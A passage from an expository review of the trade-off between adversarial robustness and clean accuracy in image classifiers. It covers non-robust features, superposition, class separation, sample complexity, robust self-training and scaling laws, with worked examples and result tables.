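Changing only the training pictures raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from about 4% to 48%, so the fragility of standard networks doesn't come from the training procedure alone. The network trained on the altered pictures is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, partly because those pictures don't look like the test pictures. A network trained on such a set had 62% robust accuracy on unseen pictures altered in the same way. Ilyas and colleagues tried up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a second attack, which didn't lower robust accuracy much further, but their tests predate AutoAttack, so the true figure may be lower.

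### Learning from labels that look wrong

Their other experiment tested whether a network can learn to classify from non-robust features alone. They chose a new label for each training picture and perturbed the picture until a standard network gave that label. On CIFAR-10 the ℓ2 budget was 0.5, so a picture of a cat relabeled "deer" still looked like a cat. They trained a new network on the perturbed pictures with the new labels and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

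One version used randomly chosen new labels. The other shifted every label to the next class in the list, so all cats were labelled "deer" and all dogs were labelled "frog". Both versions were also run on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad kinds of animal.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
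| Perturbed pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Shifting the training labels makes the test harder, because a network that learned from the visible animals would call every test cat a deer and get almost everything wrong. The trained network instead gave 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures their correct label and only 16.2% the shifted one, where guessing would give about 10%. The perturbations added to cats labelled as deer must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of deer, and the network relied on those patterns more than on the visible cat.

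The result depended on using a standard network to make the perturbations. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network instead, a network trained on the perturbed pictures gave 5.8% of test pictures their correct label and 65.5% the shifted one. In case they had tuned their settings to the usual test pictures, they also tested the original networks on a newer set, CIFAR-10.1. Accuracy was 44% for the network trained on shifted labels and 55% for the one trained on random labels.

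So networks can learn to classify from patterns that people don't notice. The experiments don't show that a network must lose accuracy if it stops using them. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which ordinary training picks up a non-robust feature, even though a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists and adversarial training finds it.

### Objections to the feature account

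The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment on the experiments. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but each rewrote the relabelling experiment from scratch and got it to work.

Goh objected that a perturbation can also carry a little of a robust feature. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can move it by 0.1. The attacker can't reverse the feature, but with random labels it starts out unrelated to the new label, so a shift of 0.1 creates a correlation that a network can learn. Goh found that this leakage explained a small part of the result with random labels and found no sign of it with shifted labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that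 they designed the shifted version for this reason, since its robust features point strongly to the wrong label. Leakage may matter more for the random labels than Goh's estimate suggests, because perturbations made with a robust network and random labels taught a new network to classify 25.2% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. The 43.7% from shifted labels is therefore the stronger evidence.

Eric Wallace showed that this kind of learning doesn't require adversarial perturbations. A network trained only on another model's mistakes, with the wrong answers as labels, also learns to classify ordinary pictures. If the first model calls a horse on grass a frog because of the green background, the second can learn that green suggests a frog, which is often true. The relabelling experiment might then be another way of copying one model into another. Engstrom and colleagues accept the comparison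 but argue that only features can pass between networks of different designs, and that copied features wouldn't help on new pictures unless they predicted the label. This seems right, but it doesn't establish what the features are.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than hidden quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are generally useful. If they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, which is a stricter test than learning to predict one set of labels.

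Nakkiran objected that some adversarial examples involve no useful features. He constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about real pictures. He also built a dataset without non-robust features, and networks trained on it still became fragile if some labels were wrong or if the networks overfitted, learning accidents of their training examples. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that the ones that do would remain after the other causes were fixed. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps this distinction and calls examples that exploit blind spots in one particular network "adversarial bugs".

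### Features that share space inside a network

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to the way networks store features. A layer with n neurons has only n directions at right angles to one another, but if most features are absent from most pictures, it can store many more than n features by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, in which an active feature makes every feature with an overlapping direction appear slightly active too.

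On ordinary pictures few features are active at once, so the interference is small, and the network can learn a threshold that removes it. An attacker can instead activate many overlapping features a little, all chosen to push the same target feature. If feature i changes by δᵢ and overlaps the target by cᵢ, the target changes by

c₁δ₁ + c₂δ₂ + … + cₘδₘ

Each term may be negligible while the sum passes the threshold. Many tiny pixel changes add up the same way in a linear classifier, but here the addition happens inside the network, and an attacker can exploit it at every layer.

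Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 under one of their two attacks, but vulnerability dipped when features shared directions in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension, and in one comparison the standard network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. These networks have no labels to predict, so the experiment shows that fragility can arise without non-robust features as Ilyas and colleagues define them.

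The evidence from image networks is less direct, because nobody can measure superposition in them exactly. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features, on standard and robust versions of ResNet-18. The autoencoders rebuilt the robust networks' activations more accurately, as expected if those networks have less superposition. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

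Superposition predicts both results, but the account of Ilyas and colleagues can also explain at least the better reconstruction. If adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, the network has fewer features to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in an image network to test whether robustness would change too, and they accept that superposition may be only one of several causes.

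They also interpret the relabelling experiment differently. In their view, a perturbation towards "deer" activates a mixture of overlapping features, each useful for classifying pictures, and the new network learns from that mixture. This explains why the training works, but only if features overlap in similar ways in networks of different designs. Ilyas and colleagues need only assume that different networks learn similar features from the same data, which they also give as a reason why attacks transfer.

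The two accounts differ most in what they imply about the loss of accuracy. Gorton and Lewis call the trade-off unavoidable if superposition is the main cause, because storing features in shared space gives a network the capacity of a much larger one, and a robust network would have to give up some of that capacity. But a larger network could in principle store the same features with less overlap. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, a larger network would not help, because even the classifier with the highest possible accuracy on clean data is fragile.

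## Why an accurate and robust classifier may still exist

The proof of Tsipras and colleagues depends on classes that overlap. If real image classes don't overlap, the proof doesn't apply to them, and some classifier could be both accurate and robust. But networks of practical size might be unable to represent that classifier, or training might never find it.

### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, gave a short argument that such a classifier exists. Suppose that any two pictures from different classes are more than 2ε apart, in the norm that limits the attacker. Define the distance from a picture x to a class as the distance to the nearest picture that could belong to that class:

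dist(x, class i) = min over z in class i of ‖x − z‖

The classifier returns the class closest to the picture. A picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the class "cat" and more than 2ε from every other class. A perturbation of size ε changes each distance by at most ε. The perturbed picture is therefore at most ε from "cat" and more than ε from every other class, so the classifier still returns "cat". It makes no mistakes on clean pictures or on pictures perturbed by up to ε.

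Yang and colleagues tested whether real images meet the condition by measuring the ℓ∞ distance between the closest images with different labels in four datasets, including SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers. They repeated the measurement with random labels on the images.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Required gap, 2ε | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair | Closest training pair, random labels |
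|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the true labels, every gap is large enough. The researchers first had to remove a few bad examples, such as an SVHN picture that appears twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, and three Restricted ImageNet pictures labelled both cat and dog. The Restricted ImageNet budget is small, but the gap of 0.180 would also be enough for RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255, which requires a gap of about 0.031.

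### What a sample can show about separation

These gaps between classes are weaker evidence for an accurate and robust classifier than they look. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any single value, so two CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.212 apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by 54 levels out of 255. Almost any two photographs differ by that much in at least one value.

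CIFAR-10 and MNIST both still pass the test with random labels. For CIFAR-10, the closest pair is 0.125 apart and the required gap is 0.062. But nobody can predict random labels on new pictures, so a sample can pass the test even when no classifier could be accurate on new data, let alone robust. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 training picture to the nearest one with a different label is also almost the same for true labels (0.479) and random ones (0.476).

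The argument holds only if the whole distribution is separated, including pictures that nobody has taken. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish this, but argue that pairs of similar pictures from different classes must be rare because the test sets contain hardly any. This inference is reasonable for pictures close to a training picture, but 50,000 pictures cover very little of a space with 3,072 dimensions. The classifier in the proof also uses distances to complete classes, and one that used distances to the training pictures instead could be far less accurate.

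### Overlapping classes in one dimension

If the classes overlap, no classifier is perfect, but the most accurate classifier and the most robust one may still be nearly the same. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) derived the best robust classifier for two normally distributed classes of unequal size.

Take a single measurement x. The common class makes up 80% of examples and has mean −1, the rare class makes up 20% and has mean +1, and both have variance 1. The most accurate classifier picks the rare class when x is above the point where the two classes are equally likely:

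t = ln(0.8 / 0.2) / 2 ≈ 0.693

An attacker with a budget of 0.2 moves every example 0.2 towards the other side of the threshold. The effect is the same as moving the class means to −0.8 and +0.8, so the best threshold under attack is

t = ln(0.8 / 0.2) / (2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.866

| Classifier | Threshold | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.693 | 11.2% | 14.6% |
| Most robust | 0.866 | 11.4% | 14.4% |

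The threshold moves because the attack turns every correctly classified example within 0.2 of it into a mistake. At 0.693 the two classes are equally dense. To the right of that point, the density of the common class falls faster than that of the rare class rises, so a threshold further right has fewer examples near it. Moving the threshold right raises the rare class's clean error from 37.9% to 44.7% and lowers the common class's from 4.5% to 3.1%.

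With equal shares the logarithm is zero, and both thresholds are at 0 for any budget below 1. The same classifier therefore minimizes both clean error (15.9%) and error under attack (21.2%). Robust training does not have to reduce clean accuracy here, even though the classes overlap heavily.

With unequal shares, the loss grows quickly with the budget. At ε = 0.5, the best robust threshold is 1.386 and clean error reaches 13.7%. As ε approaches 1, the threshold goes to infinity and the classifier gives every example the common label, for a clean error of 20%. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) shows that unequal shares always reduce the lowest possible clean error but can raise the clean error of the most robust classifier. In the example above, this starts when ε passes 0.5. At ε = 0.7, going from equal shares to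 60% and 40% reduces the lowest possible clean error from 15.9% to 15.4%, but raises the robust classifier's from 15.9% to 17.7%.

Dobriban and colleagues also proved that when the attacker has an ℓ2 budget, for any classifier on such data, in any number of dimensions, some linear classifier does at least as well on both clean and attacked examples. So a deep network, more data or more computation can't remove this trade-off. Unequal shares can't explain the loss on CIFAR-10, because its ten classes are the same size. But the result for equal shares covers only two classes. Dobriban and colleagues show that with three classes in a row, a classifier that never returns the middle label can be more robust than the most accurate one.

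### How far the robust boundary can move

In the example, a budget of 0.2 moved the threshold by 0.173. In October 2026, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved a limit on this movement for a much wider range of two-class problems. They compare the Bayes classifier with the classifier that has the lowest error under attack, and they allow a classifier to be any division of the space into two regions. Within any bounded part of the space, the distance between the two classifiers' regions is at most

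- C₀√ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners;
- C₁ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth.

The distance here is the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point in either region to the other region. C₀ and C₁ depend on the data but not on ε.

The theorem has three main assumptions. Both classes must have continuous densities that don't change too abruptly near the Bayes boundary. Data must occur everywhere in the input space. The difference between the two densities must also grow at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. Together, these assumptions mean that both classes occur at the boundary. The theorem therefore applies to overlapping classes but not to the case Yang and colleagues studied, in which an empty gap separates the classes.

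Corners make the limit weaker because a robust classifier rounds them off. Under attack, every example close to the boundary is at risk, so a shorter boundary means fewer mistakes. Cutting a corner at a distance r from its tip shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which prevents errors in proportion to εr. It also mislabels the examples in the cut-off corner, and these errors grow as r³. The two effects balance when r is proportional to √ε. A smooth boundary has no corners, so it moves less. The one-dimensional example fits the smooth case, since halving the budget to 0.1 cuts the movement of the threshold from 0.173 to 0.077.

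The theorem limits the distance between the two boundaries but doesn't directly limit the error. The loss of clean accuracy depends on how many examples lie between the boundaries and how unevenly their labels are split. In the one-dimensional example the loss is small, because the two labels are almost equally likely near the Bayes threshold. A gap of the same width could reduce accuracy much more where examples are dense.

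The limit may also be too loose to matter for images. With a smooth boundary, C₁ is the number of dimensions multiplied by a factor that depends on the densities. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of ε = 8/255, the number of dimensions times ε is about 96, but no two images are more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Unless the density factor is below about 0.01, the limit is larger than any possible distance between images.

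Morris and colleagues proved the same limits for classifiers built from a finite sample, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension d, roughly as (1/ε)^(1.5d) for a boundary with corners and slightly more than (1/ε)^(2d) for a smooth one. With ε = 8/255, a smooth boundary in only ten dimensions would need about 10³⁰ examples, and for the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture the number has more than 9,000 digits. The theorem is good evidence that robustness and accuracy are compatible when the classifier is unrestricted and data is unlimited, but it doesn't explain what happens when a classifier is trained on 50,000 pictures.

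### Judging a perturbed input by its own label

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame part of the conflict on how researchers define robust error. Write p for the true label probabilities, q for the classifier's probabilities and D for a measure of how much the two differ. The usual robust error compares the classifier's output at the perturbed input x′ with the truth at the original input x:

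max over x′ of D( p(y | x), q(y | x′) )

They propose comparing it with the truth at x′ instead:

max over x′ of D( p(y | x′), q(y | x′) )

A classifier that reproduces the true probabilities everywhere has the best possible clean accuracy, and under the new definition it also has zero robust error, so the two goals no longer conflict. Under the usual definition, even the true probabilities are not optimal, because the classifier has to give the same answer throughout the ε-ball around x although the true probabilities vary inside it. In the one-dimensional example, the probability of the rare class rises from 40% at 0.2 below the Bayes threshold to 60% at 0.2 above it.

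The new definition also reverses which threshold counts as robust. If the correct answer is the more likely label at the point where the example ends up, the threshold at 0.693 is never wrong, but the threshold at 0.866 is wrong whenever an attacker can move an example to a point between the two.

On image benchmarks, though, the two definitions give the same robust accuracy if the perturbation budgets leave the correct label unchanged, as they are meant to. Pang and colleagues accept this and use the ordinary tests. They change only training, where the usual loss pushes the classifier towards constant probabilities even though a constant label would be enough.

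They can't train on the new error directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs. They show that when D is a true distance, the old and new errors differ by at most a constant C. This constant is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Lowering the old error helps reduce the new one at first, but once the old error falls below C, lowering it further tends to raise the new one. This led them to replace the usual training loss with a squared error.

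On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the change, together with a cap on the loss, raised clean accuracy from 82.46% to 82.80% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.39% to 49.63%. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, clean accuracy rose from 81.47% to 83.75% and robust accuracy from 49.14% to 49.57%. These gains are useful and require no extra computation, but a standard ResNet-18 reaches about 94% clean accuracy, so the definition accounts for only a small part of the drop in clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues also expect a trade-off to remain whenever training data is limited.

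### Whether a network can represent it

The arguments that an accurate and robust classifier exists place no restrictions on the classifier, which could even compute an input's distance to every possible image of a cat. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) argued that the trade-off may arise because the classifiers in use are too simple, even when the task permits both accuracy and robustness.

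In Nakkiran's first example, each input value equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and has the opposite sign otherwise. With 40,000 such values, a linear classifier that adds them up is right 99.997% of the time. The sum is typically about 800 from zero, but an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can shift it by 20,000, so the classifier is almost always wrong under attack. A classifier that uses only one value is safe from this attack but is only 51% accurate. Nakkiran proved that all linear classifiers that add up some of the values and ignore the others face this trade-off, with error under attack approaching 100% as clean error approaches zero.

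A slightly more complex classifier avoids it by rounding every value to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding them. Rounding undoes the attack completely, so this classifier's robust accuracy is also 99.997%.

Rounding works only because the inputs take two values, so Nakkiran built a second example that has no simple fix. Each input contains a string of n bits, and the label is a function of those bits that takes exponentially long to compute. The input also contains a number that reveals the label but is small enough for an attacker to erase. A standard classifier uses that number to label all unaltered inputs correctly. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but it has to compute the hard function. Nakkiran grants that such functions are unlikely to occur in nature. The example shows that robustness can require a far more complex classifier, but it doesn't settle whether this is true for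 photographs.

Ordinary networks can at least be robust on a fixed set of images. Yang and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with the test images included, and it reached 100.00% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy on them. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a network can robustly fit any well-separated training set if it has roughly as many parameters as the set has input values, about 150 million for CIFAR-10. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) shows that robust fitting takes no more parameters than ordinary fitting when the perturbation is small compared with the gap between classes, and that the number grows as the perturbation gets closer to the gap.

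Classifying new images robustly is much harder. Li, Jin and colleagues proved that for some separated distributions, a network needs a number of parameters exponential in the input dimension to have low robust error on unseen data. This holds even when a linear classifier could separate the classes and the allowed perturbations are arbitrarily small. If the data varies in only k directions, the number is exponential in k instead. They conjecture that this limit on networks, rather than a weakness in the training algorithms, explains the poor robustness of real models on test data.

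Their proof concerns worst-case distributions, however, and photographs may be easier. They found that, for separated data in general, even ordinary accuracy can require exponentially large networks, yet moderately sized networks classify photographs well.

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) provides some experimental support for Nakkiran's view. Making image classifiers more complex usually improved their accuracy under four gradient attacks, including PGD. But making them simpler could help instead under Pixle, an attack that uses the model's scores and no gradients. This support is weak because gains that appear only under gradient attacks can be a sign of gradient masking.

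### Whether training finds it

Training can fail to find a robust network even when one exists. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves this for standard training on data in well-separated clusters. An idealised form of gradient descent leads a two-layer network to a solution that is accurate on new data but easy to attack.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that adversarial training can fail too. Its artificial data contains both simple and complex features, and above a certain perturbation budget a classifier needs both kinds to be fully robust. Below that budget, adversarially trained networks used only the simple features. Above it, their accuracy was 50% with or without an attack, the same as guessing between two labels.

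Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 produced a network that was accurate and fairly robust on the training pictures. It classified 99.8% of them correctly, and 93.5% under a 10-step PGD attack. On the test pictures, it classified 83.5% correctly, and 43.5% under attack. They conclude that current training methods cause the trade-off, because the methods that give robust networks also generalise poorly. On SVHN, adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 91.7% to 93.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy to 85.2% but left robust accuracy about the same.

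A gap between training and test pictures could equally come from having too few pictures. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that even for linear classifiers, on some well-separated distributions, the number of examples needed for robustness grows with the dimension, while the number needed for accuracy doesn't.

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that ordinary adversarial training gives up some clean accuracy without gaining robustness. The researchers selected the CIFAR-10 training pictures that a ResNet-18 classifies correctly when unperturbed but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening or removing the perturbations on these pictures during adversarial training hardly changed the network's final robustness, but a suitably reduced perturbation gave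 better clean accuracy than the full one. Weakening the perturbations on the other pictures made the network much less robust.

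## How limited data and model size create a trade-off

Many different networks can label the same 50,000 training pictures correctly and still disagree about new ones. Training produces one of these networks, usually one that is simple in some sense, such as having small weights. An accurate and robust classifier may be among them, but if the training pictures don't rule out the others, training can easily produce one of those instead. More pictures rule out more of the wrong networks. A larger network can represent more classifiers, which matters when a small one can't represent the accurate and robust one.

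### Robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robustness can require far more examples than accuracy, even in a very simple problem. In their problem, each example has d features and a label y of +1 or −1. Feature i has mean θᵢy and standard deviation σ, and the learner has to estimate each θᵢ from labelled examples.

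Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every θᵢ is +1 or −1. A learner can use the features of a single labelled example as the weights of a linear classifier, flipping their signs if the label is −1. These weights are mostly noise, but the noise is unrelated to the noise in any new example, so it largely cancels when summed over 10,000 features. The classifier is right about 99.99% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can exploit the noise in the weights. The average score for the correct label is about 10,000 on clean data. The 10,000 weights have an average absolute value of about 4.1, so the attacker can lower the score by 0.5 × 4.1 × 10,000, or about 20,000, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. Averaging ten labelled examples removes much of the noise from the weights and raises robust accuracy above 99%.

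In general, if σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, while a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that, at this noise level, no learning algorithm can do much better than guessing under attack with fewer than about

ε²√d / log d

examples, again up to a constant. A problem with 100 times as many features may therefore need roughly ten times as many examples for robustness, but still only one for accuracy.

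In the proof, an attacker computes the best estimate of θ from the labelled training examples, then subtracts it from every new +1 example and adds it to every −1 example. The two classes then look identical to anyone who knows only the training examples. With few training examples, the estimate is close to zero in every feature, so the shift stays within the allowed perturbation size. The same shift works against every classifier trained on those examples, whatever its design, which is a simple case of transfer.

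The number of training examples needed also depends on the kind of data. If every feature is exactly +1 or −1, as in Nakkiran's construction, one training example is enough to learn a robust classifier that rounds its inputs first. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, and adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images that Schmidt and colleagues needed for robustness. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

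An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified the training pictures almost perfectly under attack, but on the test pictures its robust accuracy was only 47% and its clean accuracy about 87%. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training pictures, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer pictures than robust accuracy did.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, built a much more extreme case, which resembles Nakkiran's second example. Each input contains a string of +1s and −1s, plus a tiny number that reveals the label but that an attacker can erase. A random lookup table gives the label for every possible string. A robust classifier needs this table, but the training examples reveal only the entries for the strings they contain. With strings of 22 values, the table has about 4.2 million entries, so any method that learns from 50,000 examples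 has less than 51% robust accuracy on average.

Photographs are much more regular than a random table, so this proves only that such a shortage is possible. But Prach and Lampert found something like the tiny number in real pictures. When they kept only directions in pixel space that contain very little of the variation between pictures, networks could still classify the pictures well. A robust classifier can't use those directions, because a small perturbation can overwrite them.

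### How correct labels can raise clean error

A shortage of examples explains low robust accuracy more directly than it explains the loss of clean accuracy. Adversarial training adds perturbed pictures to the training data, and these can reduce clean accuracy even though their labels are correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can happen even when there is no noise and the model can represent the true function exactly.

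Their simplest example has three input features and a linear model that predicts a number:

y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃

Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training input is (0, 0, 1), with the correct value 1. Any weights (θ₁, θ₂, θ₃) with θ₃ = 1 fit it, and the learner returns the smallest, (0, 0, 1). Now add a perturbed input, (1, 1, 0), whose correct value is also 1. The weights must then also satisfy θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, and the smallest that do are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The added input moves the first weight closer to its true value of 1 but moves the second away from its true value of 0.

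The effect on clean error depends on how much each feature varies in new data. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the average squares of the first two features. If both are 1, the extra point halves the clean error, from 1 to 0.5. If λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 10, it raises the clean error from 1 to 2.75, because a mistake in the second weight now adds ten times as much error. With these true weights, the extra point raises the clean error whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁.

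Raghunathan and colleagues show the same effect by fitting the smoothest possible curve to a few points on a staircase. The points lie close to a straight line, so the fitted curve is a straight line with a small error. They then add perturbed points just to the left and right of each training point, at the same height, since each step is flat. The curve now has to be level around every training point, and the smoothest such curve bends far away from the staircase where there is little data.

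They proved that adding points can't raise the linear model's clean error if the training data, including those points, covers every direction of the input space. It also can't raise the error if all directions matter equally for it, as when λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1. The harm therefore comes from having too little data together with a preference for small weights that doesn't match the data. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training narrowed as they used more labelled images.

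### Repairing the fit with unlabelled data

If the standard model is accurate on most inputs, its predictions can keep the robust model from bending away. Robust self-training does this in two steps:

1. Train a standard model on the labelled data and use it to label a large unlabelled set.
2. Train a new model on both sets, with a loss that rewards fitting these labels and keeping the same output under attack.

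In the three-feature example with λ₂ = 10, the new model must still satisfy θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, but it stays as close as possible to the standard model's predictions on typical inputs. These inputs vary most in the second feature, so the second weight stays small. The weights are about (0.91, 0.09, 1), and the clean error is 0.09, compared with 1 for the standard model and 2.75 for the model trained with the extra point alone. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear models with unlimited unlabelled data and no noise, the self-trained model's clean error is never higher than the standard model's, and its robust error equals its clean error.

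They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled pictures, a WideResNet-28-10 and a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Training | Unlabelled pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra pictures raised the robust network's clean accuracy by 4.5 points. They also helped the standard network, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows, where the gap is 4.6 points, down from 7.9 without the extra pictures. Self-training therefore removed about two-fifths of the gap. Another method used the same pictures without the standard network's labels, training the network only to keep its output stable under attack. It reached just 83.2% clean accuracy, which suggests that the labels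 matter, as the theory predicts.

### Why more data can widen the gap or close it

Tsipras and colleagues seem to have found the opposite trend. They trained networks on subsets of different sizes and compared clean accuracy. Adversarial training improved accuracy when there were few images, especially on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added images, and beyond some point the robust networks were less accurate than the standard one.

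The three-feature example is consistent with both the benefit and the harm of adversarial training. A handwritten 3 stays a 3 when its pixels change slightly, but a network trained on few digits may not have learned this. Adversarial training teaches this directly, so Tsipras and colleagues compare its effect to that of data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of pictures. A network given standard training on many digits has less to gain from adversarial training.

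*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) studies a simple classification problem. In its one-dimensional version, a single feature has mean y and standard deviation 2. The learner gives it a weight between −1 and 1 that maximizes the average score for the correct label on the training examples. A robust learner maximizes the same average under attack, so it gives the feature zero weight if the average signal in its training examples is smaller than the budget ε. The table shows the average score on new, unperturbed examples, calculated from the paper's formulas. The highest possible score is 1.

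| Training examples | Standard | Robust, ε = 0.5 | Robust, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.16 |

At the smaller budget, the gap between the standard and robust learners grows from 0.01 to 0.11 and then almost disappears. At the larger budget, the attacker can reverse the feature, so a robust learner should ignore it. More examples make this clearer, so the robust learner's clean score falls. An attacker can also reverse the weak features in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, so no amount of data removes the trade-off there.

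The experiment by Tsipras and colleagues therefore can't show whether the growing gap they measured is temporary or permanent. The narrowing gap on CIFAR-10 suggests that at least part of it is temporary. The two groups used different networks and budgets, so their curves can't be compared point by point.

### Robust overfitting and the law of robustness

Adversarial training can also go on for too long. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes robust overfitting, which Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter documented in 2020. The loss on attacked training pictures keeps falling while performance on attacked test pictures gets worse. The network is fitting the neighbourhoods of particular training pictures, which doesn't carry over to new ones.

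Fitting those neighbourhoods also takes a large network. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke made this precise in 2021 with what they call a law of robustness. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

A small L means that a small perturbation can't change the output much. The law applies when a network with p parameters fits n noisy training labels more closely than the noise should allow. For a broad class of distributions with d input dimensions, L must then be at least about

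√(nd / p)

Roughly n parameters are enough to fit the labels, but a smooth fit needs about nd. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 150 million. The true requirement may be much lower, because pictures vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values. The law also gives only a necessary condition and concerns the training data, so a large, smooth network can still classify new pictures badly.

Bubeck and Sellke left the connection to robustness on new data as an open problem, and More and colleagues make progress on it. Suppose the noise in the labels has variance 0.25, and a function with L = 1 fits every training label exactly. A perturbation of length 0.1 changes the function's output by at most 0.1, so its squared loss on attacked training examples is at most 0.01. On new examples, its average loss is at least 0.25, because no function can predict the noise. A smooth function that fits noisy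 labels exactly therefore has a higher robust loss on test data than on training data.

This gap implies lower bounds on L. The bound for all smooth functions together grows as n^(1/d), the same rate as in an earlier version of the law for arbitrary data. For CIFAR-10 this factor is only about 1.004, so the bound is almost uninformative for real images. The bound for functions with low robust loss also depends on the size of the perturbation. Neither bound includes the number of parameters, so it is still unknown how large a network must be to be robust on new images.

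### Scaling up with synthetic pictures

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much larger networks and more data could improve adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10. They generated up to 100 million images at each of several quality levels and adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters. They measured image quality by FID, a score for how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones. Lower is better, and 0 means no measurable difference.

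They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters N, the number of training pictures D and the FID:

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 (1 + FID)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 (1 + FID)^0.16

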